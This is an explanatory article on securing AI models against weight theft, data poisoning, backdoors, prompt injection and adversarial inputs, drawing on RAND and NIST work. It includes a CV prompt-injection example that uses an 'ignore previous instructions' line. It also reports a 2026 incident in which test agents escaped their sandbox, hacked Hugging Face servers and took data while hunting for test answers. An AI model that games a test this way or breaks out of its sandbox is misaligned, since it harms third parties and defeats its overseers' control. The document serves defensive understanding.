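# Protecting AI models against weight theft, data poisoning and adversarial inputs

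## The two kinds of attack and what each one targets

AI security is the protection of artificial intelligence systems against people who want to steal them or make them misbehave. Most of the current concern is about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, though much of the research began with smaller models that filter spam or recognise images. There are two broad kinds of attack. One is to break into the computers that hold a model and copy it. The other is to exploit the way the model learns and responds, either by planting corrupted material in its training data or by writing an input that makes it fail. Security engineers have fought break-ins for decades, but they have fewer dependable defences against the second kind of attack because of how companies build and run these models.

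### One model, from web page to answer

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. When a user types a question, the computer processes the text with the first layer of weights, passes the result to the next layer, and continues until an answer comes out (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). The arrangement of the layers is the model's architecture. Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and suitable hardware can run the model.

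A company building a chatbot starts by collecting books, magazine articles and an enormous number of web pages, most of which it did not write and does not control. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2), points out that a training dataset is often little more than a list of links to other people's servers, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed web domains and swap in their own pages. The attacker could use those pages for data poisoning, which is any insertion or alteration of training data that makes the trained model misbehave.

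The next step is training. In the first stage, pre-training, the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next word, such as "years" after "four score and seven". The company then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller set of examples, such as sample conversations, and on ratings of the model's answers. Attackers can poison the model at this stage too, because companies sometimes gather the examples and ratings from many outside contributors. Some attackers want to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger they have chosen. A company that builds on someone else's pre-trained model also takes on whatever the supplier, or an attacker posing as one, put into it.

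Once training ends, the company has a file of weights that can be stolen. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Those models are old now, but the gap between training and running costs explains the appeal of theft. A thief with the weights needs only the computers to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The thief can then use the model without restrictions or monitoring. Thieves can take the weights from wherever the company stores them or from the servers that run the model, which need a copy.

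Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Guarding a copy of such an "open-weight" model against theft is pointless, but its users still have to worry about poisoning and hostile inputs. With a closed model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers use the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests and receive answers. Running the trained model to produce those answers is called inference.

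Two more attacks come through the API. In the first, a customer sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct some of the model's parameters or build a close functional copy (model extraction), or to train another model on the outputs (distillation). In the second, the customer writes an adversarial input, which is designed to make the model go wrong. With a language model this is often a jailbreak, which gets it to do something it was trained to refuse. Because companies now connect models to email, documents and the web, an attacker doesn't have to be a customer. For example, if a recruiter uses a language model to score job applications, an applicant can attempt a prompt injection by hiding a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

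### What each attack damages

Security engineers usually classify harm by three properties. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information have it. Integrity means that a system and its data remain as their owner intended, so the system works properly. Availability means that users can reliably access the system when they need it. Vassilev and colleagues use the same scheme but call confidentiality "privacy", the word researchers in the field had already settled on for leaks of both training data and information about the model.

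Before judging any defence, engineers also need a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and do. An AI system has many possible attackers. Rescorla counts the model's provider, the websites that supply training data, the customers, the writers of documents that customers feed in, and the outside systems the model calls on. Any of them can cause the whole system to misbehave. A filter that stops a malicious customer may do nothing about a hostile website, and both threats differ greatly from a foreign intelligence service trying to steal the weights.

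In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would change the output. In a black-box attack, they can only send queries and study the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attackers with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call the many cases in between "gray-box". Few real attackers have full knowledge. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly because a defence that survives the worst case should survive easier ones. For the same reason, they test defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs around it.

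Weight theft is ordinary intrusion against computers and people. The thief exploits a software flaw, steals a password or bribes an employee, much as they would to steal a drug formula. The owner loses confidentiality, but the model still works on the owner's servers exactly as before.

Poisoning and adversarial inputs require no intrusion. Around 2016, attackers tried to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier by sending it millions of emails, so that their later malicious messages would get through. They did not have to break into Google, because anyone can send an email. Such attacks mainly damage integrity, meaning that the system still runs but no longer does what its owner built it to do.

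The attacks on learning (poisoning and adversarial inputs) also arrive through channels that the company cannot close. A chatbot has to accept text from strangers to serve customers, and a developer who stops using the public web loses much of its training data. Defenders therefore have to separate the bad text from the good as it comes in. RAND considers the weights more tractable to protect, partly because hardly anyone who works with a model needs to read out the full file. A company can put the weights behind narrow interfaces that let people use them without copying them.

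| Attack | Stage | Access needed | What is lost | Type of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Storage and inference | Entry to the computers, or to a person who has it | Confidentiality of the weights | Ordinary security: access controls, isolation, fewer copies, caps on outgoing data |
| Copying by query | Inference | Use of the API | Confidentiality, in part: some parameters, or a working imitation | Query limits, detection of suspicious use |
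| Data poisoning | Data collection and training | A way to place or alter some of the training material | Mainly integrity, sometimes availability | Checks on sources, data filtering, robust training, searches for backdoors |
| Adversarial inputs | Inference | A way to send input, or to plant it where the model will read it | Mainly integrity; prompt injection can also cost confidentiality | Training against attacks, filters, limits on what the model can do |

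Copying a model by querying it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The owner loses some or all of what they would lose in a theft, yet the copier may have only asked questions and saved the answers. Prompt injection blurs the distinction in the second-to-last column, because an attacker who hijacks an email assistant can make it forward private messages.

### Why the remedies differ

The recruiter's problem resembles an older one called SQL injection. Many websites build database commands, written in a language called SQL, around what visitors type into a form. If the programmer is careless, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL into the form and the database will run it, which may let the visitor read or change everything stored there. Programmers can close the hole by rewriting the careless line as a parameterised query, which keeps the command separate from the visitor's text so that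 the database never treats the text as a command.

No one can do this for the CV, because the language model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's text as a single sequence of tokens. It only predicts the next token and has no separate place for commands. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes current countermeasures as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that has none. Developers can train a model to give priority to its real instructions or mark untrusted text as data, and both make an attack harder. But David C sees "a good chance" that prompt injection will never be properly fixed, and advises developers to limit what a hijacked model could do. A language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the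 remaining risk.

Other learned errors are similar. Researchers have altered stop signs so that image classifiers read them as speed limit signs. The mistake comes from the same weights that let the classifier read ordinary signs correctly, so developers cannot fix it by deleting a faulty line of code. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, traces such flaws to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which developers can seldom predict before training the model. Removing a flaw may require expensive retraining and may make the model worse at its normal work, and sometimes it is not feasible. *Securing AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly reports that patches for machine-learning flaws often fix the problem only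 partly.

A fix that works on one version of a model may fail on another, because some companies retrain their models continually on new data and others distribute a central model that each device then adapts. Musser and colleagues add that it can be hard to say what counts as an attack. Someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face-recognition camera may be trying to defeat it, or may only be keeping the sun out of their eyes. The researchers expect developers to respond by leaving systems with known weaknesses online and working to reduce the harm that results.

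Machine-learning defences also have less theory behind them. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues note that widely used machine-learning algorithms have no such proofs. Engineers therefore mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may defeat them.

A programmer who corrects a database query has dealt with every input to that query, whereas a developer who trains a model to resist a thousand known jailbreaks has learned rather little about the next one. But having a known fix did not make websites safe quickly. Hackers described SQL injection in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and it took about a decade of breaches before better habits and defaults made the flaw rare. Patching software also does not rule out weight theft, because the intruder may use a flaw that no defender has found, or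 may be an employee. RAND points to severe breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which spend heavily on security.

### How official taxonomies draw the line

Government bodies and research organisations have divided the subject in much the same way. RAND limited its work to the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It called protecting a model's integrity and availability important but left both out of scope. Its list of theft routes omits training-data poisoning and any prompt injection that doesn't lead to running code, because RAND considered a weight thief unlikely to need them.

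Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying computer platforms to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. They classify an attack by the type of system (predictive, such as a spam filter, or generative, such as a chatbot), the stage at which the attacker strikes, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. For generative systems, they name four capabilities: control of some training data, the ability to send queries, control of documents or other resources that the model will read, and control of the model itself.

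An attacker might buy an old web domain and fill it with text meant to plant a backdoor in a future chatbot. The target is a generative system, the stage is training, the capability is control of training data, and the attacker may know almost nothing about the model. The goal depends on what the backdoor does. Vassilev and colleagues would classify the attack under integrity if the backdoor makes the chatbot give false answers, and under privacy if it leaks private data. A backdoor that switches off the chatbot's refusals belongs to a fourth goal, which they add for generative systems. They call it misuse enablement, meaning getting around an owner's restrictions on a model's use. Most jailbreaks belong there too, though they also count as integrity attacks in the broader sense, since a jailbroken model does what its owner tried to prevent.

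The scheme sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, so one technique can appear in several categories. Prompt injection through a document, for example, appears under availability, integrity and privacy because an attacker can use it against all three.

Both documents cover copying a model by querying it. RAND counts extraction and distillation among the routes to a model's weights or an imitation of them, while Vassilev and colleagues class extraction as a breach of privacy. Neither document is a complete guide for a company that must defend one system against all attackers. Vassilev and colleagues say that such a company will have to combine machine learning defences with secure software practice, and that how the two fit together still needs working out. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is one attempt to put both in a single set of requirements. The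 government justified a separate code for AI by citing ways AI differs from other software, including data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.

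## How model weights can be stolen

Model weights are the product of most of what a developer spends on computing, training data and research, and a thief can run them without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND follow-up on protecting research ideas, compares stealing weights with stealing a training method. A stolen method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, whereas stolen weights immediately give the thief a working model, which they can adapt to their own purposes with further training.

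### RAND's list of attack routes

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, 14 senior staff from companies building the most advanced models, and two specialists in insider threats. It listed 38 "attack vectors", techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights. RAND included most of them because it found evidence of their use in real attacks. For a few, it relied on experts who said they knew of secret cases or who expected the technique to emerge soon. The real cases come mainly from technology companies and government bodies, and few involve AI, since attackers were using most of these techniques long before today's language models.

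RAND also sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
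| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal gangs, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists with state support, for a year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the strongest states |

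The experts scored how feasible each technique was for each class. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, each further point raises the range by 20 percentage points, and 5 means more than 80 percent. The hypothetical target is an average technology company with only standard protections. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain, so a 5 does not mean a more than 80 percent chance that the model is stolen. Each score also covers only one operation, and the risk grows with repeated attempts. If ten groups each had a 20 percent chance and their attempts were independent, there would be about an 89 percent chance that at least one succeeded.

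The table below gives one example from each of RAND's nine categories, with the scores for the technique used.

| Category (number of techniques) | Example | Scores, OC1 to OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | The SamSam ransomware gang attacked computers in 2015–2018 through flaws identified in 2010–2012 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | A hacker got into Uber in 2022 by deceiving an employee | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 |
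| Undermining the access control system (4) | The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and weakened its products | 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 |
| Bypassing the main security system (3) | A thief took a US government employee's laptop, which held copied records on 17.5 million veterans and serving troops | 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Researchers found a flaw in graphics chips that let one program read another's data, possibly including weights | 1, 2, 4, 4, 5 |
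| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Suspected state hackers used USB sticks to get malware onto computers with no network connection | 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 |
| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Intruders posing as night cleaners fitted keystroke recorders at a London bank | 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Hackers reached the retailer Target's customer data through its heating and ventilation contractor | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
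| Human intelligence (5) | Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 |

The AI-specific group also includes extraction, distillation and prompts that make a model run malicious code. Only three of the 38 techniques score as high as 3 for amateurs: attacking unpatched software, deceiving staff, and using exposed passwords or keys.

Techniques at the other end score 1 for the first three attacker classes but higher for OC4 or OC5. RAND counts eight of these, although nine rows of its score table fit the description. They include an armed break-in, getting a trained agent hired, and side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from a machine's power use, sounds or radio emissions. A company worried only about criminals can leave such techniques out of its plans, but one that expects an attack by a foreign state has to include them. RAND used this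 reasoning to define its five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker.

The scores are rough averages. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers, but their opinions varied widely on spies, suppliers and physical access. They were also split on side-channel attacks and on the ability of states to stockpile zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. Most agreed that no one could judge the feasibility of the AI-specific attacks with much confidence. Their views of model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

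RAND thinks the scores may understate the threat, particularly from states. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. That is a good reason for caution, but it also means outsiders have few known cases to check the highest scores against.

### From first foothold to copied file

A real theft would combine several techniques, as the breach of the password manager LastPass did. The intruder exploited a flaw in a media program on an employee's home computer, installed software that recorded keystrokes, and used the captured password to reach sensitive company material. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years.

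A weight thief would probably start with a laptop or account that isn't authorized to open the weights, then look for credentials with wider access. RAND was particularly worried about "break glass" accounts, which let certain staff bypass the normal controls in an emergency or for legal reasons. Some of the people who hold these accounts work in legal departments and know little about security. If the company has encrypted the weights, the thief also needs the key, which is small enough to leak through a side channel far too slow to carry the weights.

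The thief then has to find a copy of the weights, though not necessarily the main one. Training leaves checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished model), and researchers make temporary copies that they may forget to delete. The security team may not know that these extra copies exist.

The last step is to get the file out. The largest models take up terabytes, and their size helps the defender most at this step. Disconnecting the computers from outside networks makes every stage harder, but people still carry devices in and out and make mistakes with cables and settings. One expert told RAND that supposedly isolated networks holding US secrets had about 300 unintended communication events a year.

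### Known leaks and the part insiders play

The known leaks of leading models were much simpler and seem not to have required a break-in, because the developers had already given copies to people outside the company. In March 2023 the weights of LLaMA, a language model that Meta had been sharing with approved researchers, appeared online. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral, a French developer, confirmed the leak of a model that performed nearly as well as GPT-4, and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND judged at least one of the two models, and arguably both, to be among the best at the time. The developers could not take back the leaked copies.

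As of early December 2026, no leading developer appears to have confirmed that an intruder stole the weights of a closed model. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), but the accusation concerned distillation through queries rather than theft of weights.

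The nearest recent case is Fireworks, a US firm that runs AI models for other companies. Criminals breached it twice in October 2026, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). In the second breach, they attacked a cloud provider that hosted the firm's development machines and used it to reach Fireworks. They accessed datasets and other AI-related data. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that this data included incomplete weights belonging to some customers. In its first notice, written before the second breach, Fireworks had said there was no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. Incomplete weights may be of little use to a thief, but the case shows that a model is also exposed wherever a supplier keeps a copy.

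The lack of a confirmed theft from a leading developer is only weak evidence that none has happened. A company can disclose a theft only if it notices it, and RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups that keep a presence in a network go undetected for years.

An insider may already have access to sensitive systems and so can skip much of the work of breaking in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use RAND's original classes, which put insiders in OC3 alongside criminal gangs. An insider has far less money and expertise than a gang, but a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment. RAND's experts came to agree on few subjects, but one was that insider threats are a significant source of risk and deserve significant effort.

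The insider may not know whom they are helping. A foreign agent can pretend to be anyone and match the story to the employee's beliefs, such as by telling an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the plan will slow it down. The agent can also persuade an employee to copy one harmless-looking file, then threaten to report them unless they do more. States can even train candidates before they apply for a job, which RAND scored as 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. One trained candidate can apply to many companies because the companies tend to hire on similar criteria. But a large portion of insider risk comes from people with no bad intentions. In one set of figures RAND cites, 57 percent of employees wrote passwords on sticky notes.

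Weights are harder for an insider to steal unnoticed than research ideas. Participants in the 2026 study rated human intelligence threats to research ideas as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, since an engineer can tell someone an idea. No one can memorise terabytes of numbers, so an employee who steals weights has to copy them through the company's systems or carry out a storage device. The company has a chance to notice either.

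### How AI agents change the attacker's costs

An AI agent is a model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to work through a long task on its own. RAND classifies attackers mainly by the skilled people, time and money they have, and agents can replace some of the people. OpenAI demonstrated this by accident in July 2026.

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the filters that normally block such work. It ran the models in an isolated environment, or sandbox, with network access limited to installing software packages. Some of the tasks may have been impossible, since 198 had never been solved by any model. The models began looking for the answers elsewhere.

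According to OpenAI's technical report that August, the agents then exploited an unknown flaw in the package service and reached the internet. They inferred that the answers might be on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and found login credentials that some of its users had exposed online. They used these and flaws in the platform to obtain internal credentials and run their own commands on 41 of its production servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from one compromised server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines. They also copied private data and four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the activity involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

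The agents were looking for test answers rather than weights, but a weight thief would go through the same stages. Separately, agents gained administrator access to parts of OpenAI's own research systems. An agent running inside a developer's network starts with some of the advantages of a human insider.

The incident suggests that some expensive parts of an attack are becoming cheaper. RAND found that a single zero-day, or previously unknown flaw, sold for between $10,000 and $2.5 million. OpenAI's agents used at least three while trying to cheat on a test, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Computing was still an expense, since OpenAI allowed some agents far more of it than its customers can buy. But many agents can work at once, and these shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board, so one could continue from what another had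 found. OpenAI concluded that defenders should no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction or is limited by how much a human team can keep track of.

AI agents probably help mainly by letting small groups attempt digital attacks that once needed a much larger team. They do not give a criminal group everything a state has, such as legal cover, intercepted communications or people who can enter a building.

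Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argued that the exact details of the incident would have been hard to predict but that several independent tests had already made the models' ability clear. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a simulated company network, which it estimated would take human experts several days. Another evaluator, Irregular, had watched GPT-5.6 Sol discover zero-days in widely used software. Models were also improving quickly on ExploitGym. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) quotes results from May in which GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and an early version of Mythos solved 157.

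Epoch AI's argument about what the models could do is convincing, but whether they would do it without being told to is a separate question. OpenAI also had some warning that they might. Agents had used the package service to get onto the internet in May and had taken administrator control of the service in late June. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI took the service offline after it crashed in early July, fixed the flaws it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. The agents were back on the internet the next day. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

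How soon thieves can use agents this capable depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's restrictions. In July, Epoch AI cited estimates that the open-weight model GLM 5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It doubted that this gap reliably predicted when open models would match GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos, because those two had jumped well ahead of the earlier trend. It judged that the strongest models had so far mainly helped cybersecurity, probably because their developers restricted access to them. As evidence, it pointed to a large rise in the number of serious software flaws being reported and fixed.

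## Protecting the weights where they are stored and run

Few companies can afford to defend against every possible thief, so a developer has to decide which ones to try to stop. RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each of its attacker classes, can help with that decision. After consulting experts, RAND listed for each level the measures it considered the minimum for stopping the matching class. The lists are cumulative, so a company at SL3 also has every measure from SL1 and SL2 in place. They cover models that are being trained, used in research, used internally, offered through a public API, or run by customers on their own premises.

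### RAND's five security levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions for the weights | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, access logs, encryption where practical | None specified |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers | Weights only on servers, managed keys, tracking of copies | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Central storage, copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people | 2 |
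| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, limits built into hardware, confidential computing | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

A company can meet most of the requirements of SL1 by using up-to-date products and a large cloud provider. It installs software updates, asks staff for a second proof of identity in addition to a password, and gives them only the access their jobs need. RAND advises companies at this stage to buy security tools rather than write their own, because home-made tools are more likely to add flaws than to remove them. These measures stop hobbyists and hackers who attack targets at random, but few other attackers.

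At SL2, the company controls where the weights are by keeping them on servers, never on laptops, and monitoring the copies on its network. Many later measures depend on this control, because guarding the main copy achieves little if a forgotten checkpoint sits on an unguarded machine. The company also moves its encryption keys into a key management system, a separate service that controls who may use them. A thief who copies the encrypted weights then has to break into that service too before being able to use them. SL2 does not cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a company at this level.

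SL3 adds insiders and criminal gangs to the attackers a company must defend against. The company has to assume that an attacker may already have a staff account, know of a software flaw that the company doesn't, or have studied the system for longer than the people who built it. It responds mainly by leaving less to attack. It keeps the weights on dedicated, centrally managed machines and lets staff use the weights only through a copy-resistant interface, a small program that accepts a few kinds of request and returns results.

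A researcher who wants to know whether extra training has made a model better at chemistry needs the model's answers to test questions, but doesn't need the model file. The researcher sends the questions through the interface, which runs the model and returns the answers. Someone who steals the researcher's password can ask questions too, but can't download the model without finding a flaw in the interface. RAND therefore wants the interface to contain as little outside code as possible, all of it well established.

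Sensitive actions at SL3 also require approval from more than one person, so a spy on the staff would need an accomplice or have to deceive a colleague. The company runs an insider-threat programme, tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights, and gives them a way to report concerns. It sets up honeypots, which are decoy files or servers that no honest employee has a reason to open. It also hires an elite outside team to attack the system, shows them the design and code, and has them try what an insider might try. Suppliers have to meet a comparable standard, and RAND includes even those that provide the air conditioning. Attackers breached Target through its heating and ventilation contractor.

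SL4 should stop most of the standard operations of leading intelligence agencies. The top countries can mount more than a hundred of these a year. Such an agency may have a stock of zero-days, so the company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It isolates the machines that store the weights and enforces essential limits in hardware. For example, a separate device on the network cable can cap outgoing data, and an intruder who takes over the server can't switch it off as easily as a program. Staff leave their phones and other devices outside. The company vets its investors, occasionally tests its employees' integrity, and has its own people try to steal the weights.

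RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, apart from the copies that serve users. Strict rules on data transfer prevent even authorised staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. There is no back-up way to retrieve a lost key, which rules out the "break glass" accounts that worried RAND. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical failure. In 2024, RAND thought no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

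The layers in the last column of the table are useful only if they fail independently. If an attacker had a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of four independent layers, the chance of getting through all four would be one in 10,000. If the same administrator controlled all four, the attacker might need to bribe only one person. Strength against one type of attack also does not compensate for weakness against another. For example, even excellent software controls do not stop an intruder from stealing a disk.

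RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details at SL3, but above that they disagreed about fundamentals. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a few dozen people at most, which others called unnecessary or unworkable. Because of these disagreements, the lists for SL4 and SL5 are informed estimates of what would work, and a company that completes one still can't be sure of stopping the attackers that list is meant to stop.

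### Confidential computing and the attacks on it

One advanced measure did win overwhelming support. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or while they travel across a network, but a processor needs them in readable form to calculate with them. A normal server therefore holds them unencrypted in its memory while it runs the model. Anyone who controls the server's operating system, including an administrator at a cloud provider, can copy them from there. Confidential computing is hardware that keeps them encrypted in memory as well. It works roughly as follows:

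1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts everything it writes there, using a key that stays inside the chip. The operating system and the administrators see only scrambled data.
2. When a program starts in the protected area, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code and signs it with a secret key. This signed statement is an attestation.
3. The program sends the attestation to a key server run by the model's owner. The server checks that a genuine chip signed it and that the fingerprint matches a program the owner has approved.
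4. If so, the server sends the key for the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area. The program decrypts the weights there and begins answering questions.

Large models run on graphics chips, so these chips and their link to the main processor need the same protection. If an administrator alters the program so that it saves the weights to a disk, the fingerprint changes and the key server withholds the key. But attestation only establishes which program is running. An approved program can still have a flaw that leaks the weights, so the owner also needs the small, carefully reviewed interface from SL3.

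In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing as a major improvement that was feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production use. The following year, two groups of researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections cheaply. Both used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between the processor and its memory, to exploit a compromise chipmakers had made for speed. The same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result, and the processor doesn't fully check whether someone has replaced that result with an older one.

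The first attack, Battering RAM, came from a team led by researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Their board costs about $50 and works with DDR4, an older type of memory. It behaves normally while the computer starts up and checks its memory. The attacker then flips a switch, and the board redirects some of the processor's requests to another part of the memory, where the attacker can capture or replace the encrypted data. The team used it to read and change protected data on Intel processors and to get around attestation on AMD ones.

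The TEE.fail attack, from a team that included researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, worked on the newer DDR5 memory and required less than $1,000 in equipment. The researchers recorded the encrypted traffic between processor and memory, looked for repeated values, and used them to recover secret keys, including one that signs attestations. An attacker with that key can forge an attestation for an unprotected machine. The owner's key server would accept the signature as valid and send the key that decrypts the weights. The team showed that forged attestations also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's graphics chips, because that protection depends partly on the main processor.

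Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans to release a fix for TEE.fail. That is reasonable for customers who worry mostly about hackers on the internet, because the attacker has to install a board in the server and, for TEE.fail, also needs administrator control of the machine. But it is inadequate for a company aiming at SL4, whose expected attacker is an intelligence agency that may be able to get someone into the building.

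For SL4, RAND called for physical measures in addition to the chips' protections: more guards, detailed records of everyone who enters, and a ban on devices near the machines. Since the 2025 attacks, confidential computing looks dependable against a strong state only where those measures hold. An owner can reduce the risk from false attestations by having the key server release keys only to specific machines in trusted buildings, but that won't help if the attacker has reached one of those machines.

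### A data centre designed for SL5

By August 2026, RAND had become more optimistic about SL5, the highest security level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a design for data centers that would run trained models at that level, and RAND believes that engineers could build them today with proven technologies. The design has three main elements.

The first is partitioning, which means dividing the system into separate zones and giving each zone only the access it needs. The part that receives users' questions, for example, doesn't need to read the weights, so an intruder who takes it over still has to cross a boundary to reach them.

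Some of those boundaries use data diodes, which are connections that can physically carry data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. A hacker can't reverse the connection with software, because the equipment for sending a signal back isn't there. Diodes can't seal an inference centre completely, because it has to let questions in and answers out, but they force incoming and outgoing traffic onto separate, known routes where the operator can check the data.

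RAND also proposes formal verification for the rules that govern data passing between zones and for the most important components. Engineers write down exactly what a component may do, then prove mathematically that its design never does anything else. Ordinary testing covers only the cases someone thought to try. Proofs become much harder as a design grows, which is a good reason for RAND's insistence on minimal, purpose-built features. A proof also covers only what the engineers wrote down, so proving that a chip gives the right outputs doesn't rule out a leak through its power consumption unless their description included power.

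These protections would make the centre much less flexible, with limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. An assistant that searches the web or works in a customer's files needs more connections, and a company that changes its software every week would find the centre hard to use. RAND accepts that the design won't suit most purposes and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

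RAND also urges developers to begin detailed design and build prototypes, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than on experience with a finished centre. Because the centre only runs trained models, a company must still protect its models during training and research, when many more people need to work with them.

### Research ideas are harder to contain

A company that secures its weights may still lose the methods behind them, and a rival who learns such a method can skip some of the time and money that went into finding it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. This is roughly equivalent to tripling the available computing power each year.

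The ideas are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, so a company can't move them all to one guarded server. A few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen may be enough to reveal one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an attacker could obtain these ideas and propose five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same attacker classes as the levels for weights.

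Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or computers hold all of it. For example, one team might know how a company selects its training data and another how it adjusts the weights, while only a handful of people know how the two fit together. This limits what one spy or stolen laptop can reveal, but it also stops colleagues from noticing that an idea from one team would solve another's problem.

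At ISL3 a company formally classifies its information, separates its networks and adds controls on insiders, all of which an ordinary business could probably manage. ISL4 and ISL5 could involve shielded facilities, government-style vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting this information to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does, because the restrictions affect so much of a researcher's daily work.

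The two sets of levels are connected because someone who obtains the weights can also learn something about how the company made them. A company that wants to protect its ideas therefore has to secure the relevant models first. But it can secure its weights without protecting its ideas to the same level, and could reasonably aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its ideas if it thinks the weights are the more likely target.

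### Where developers stand

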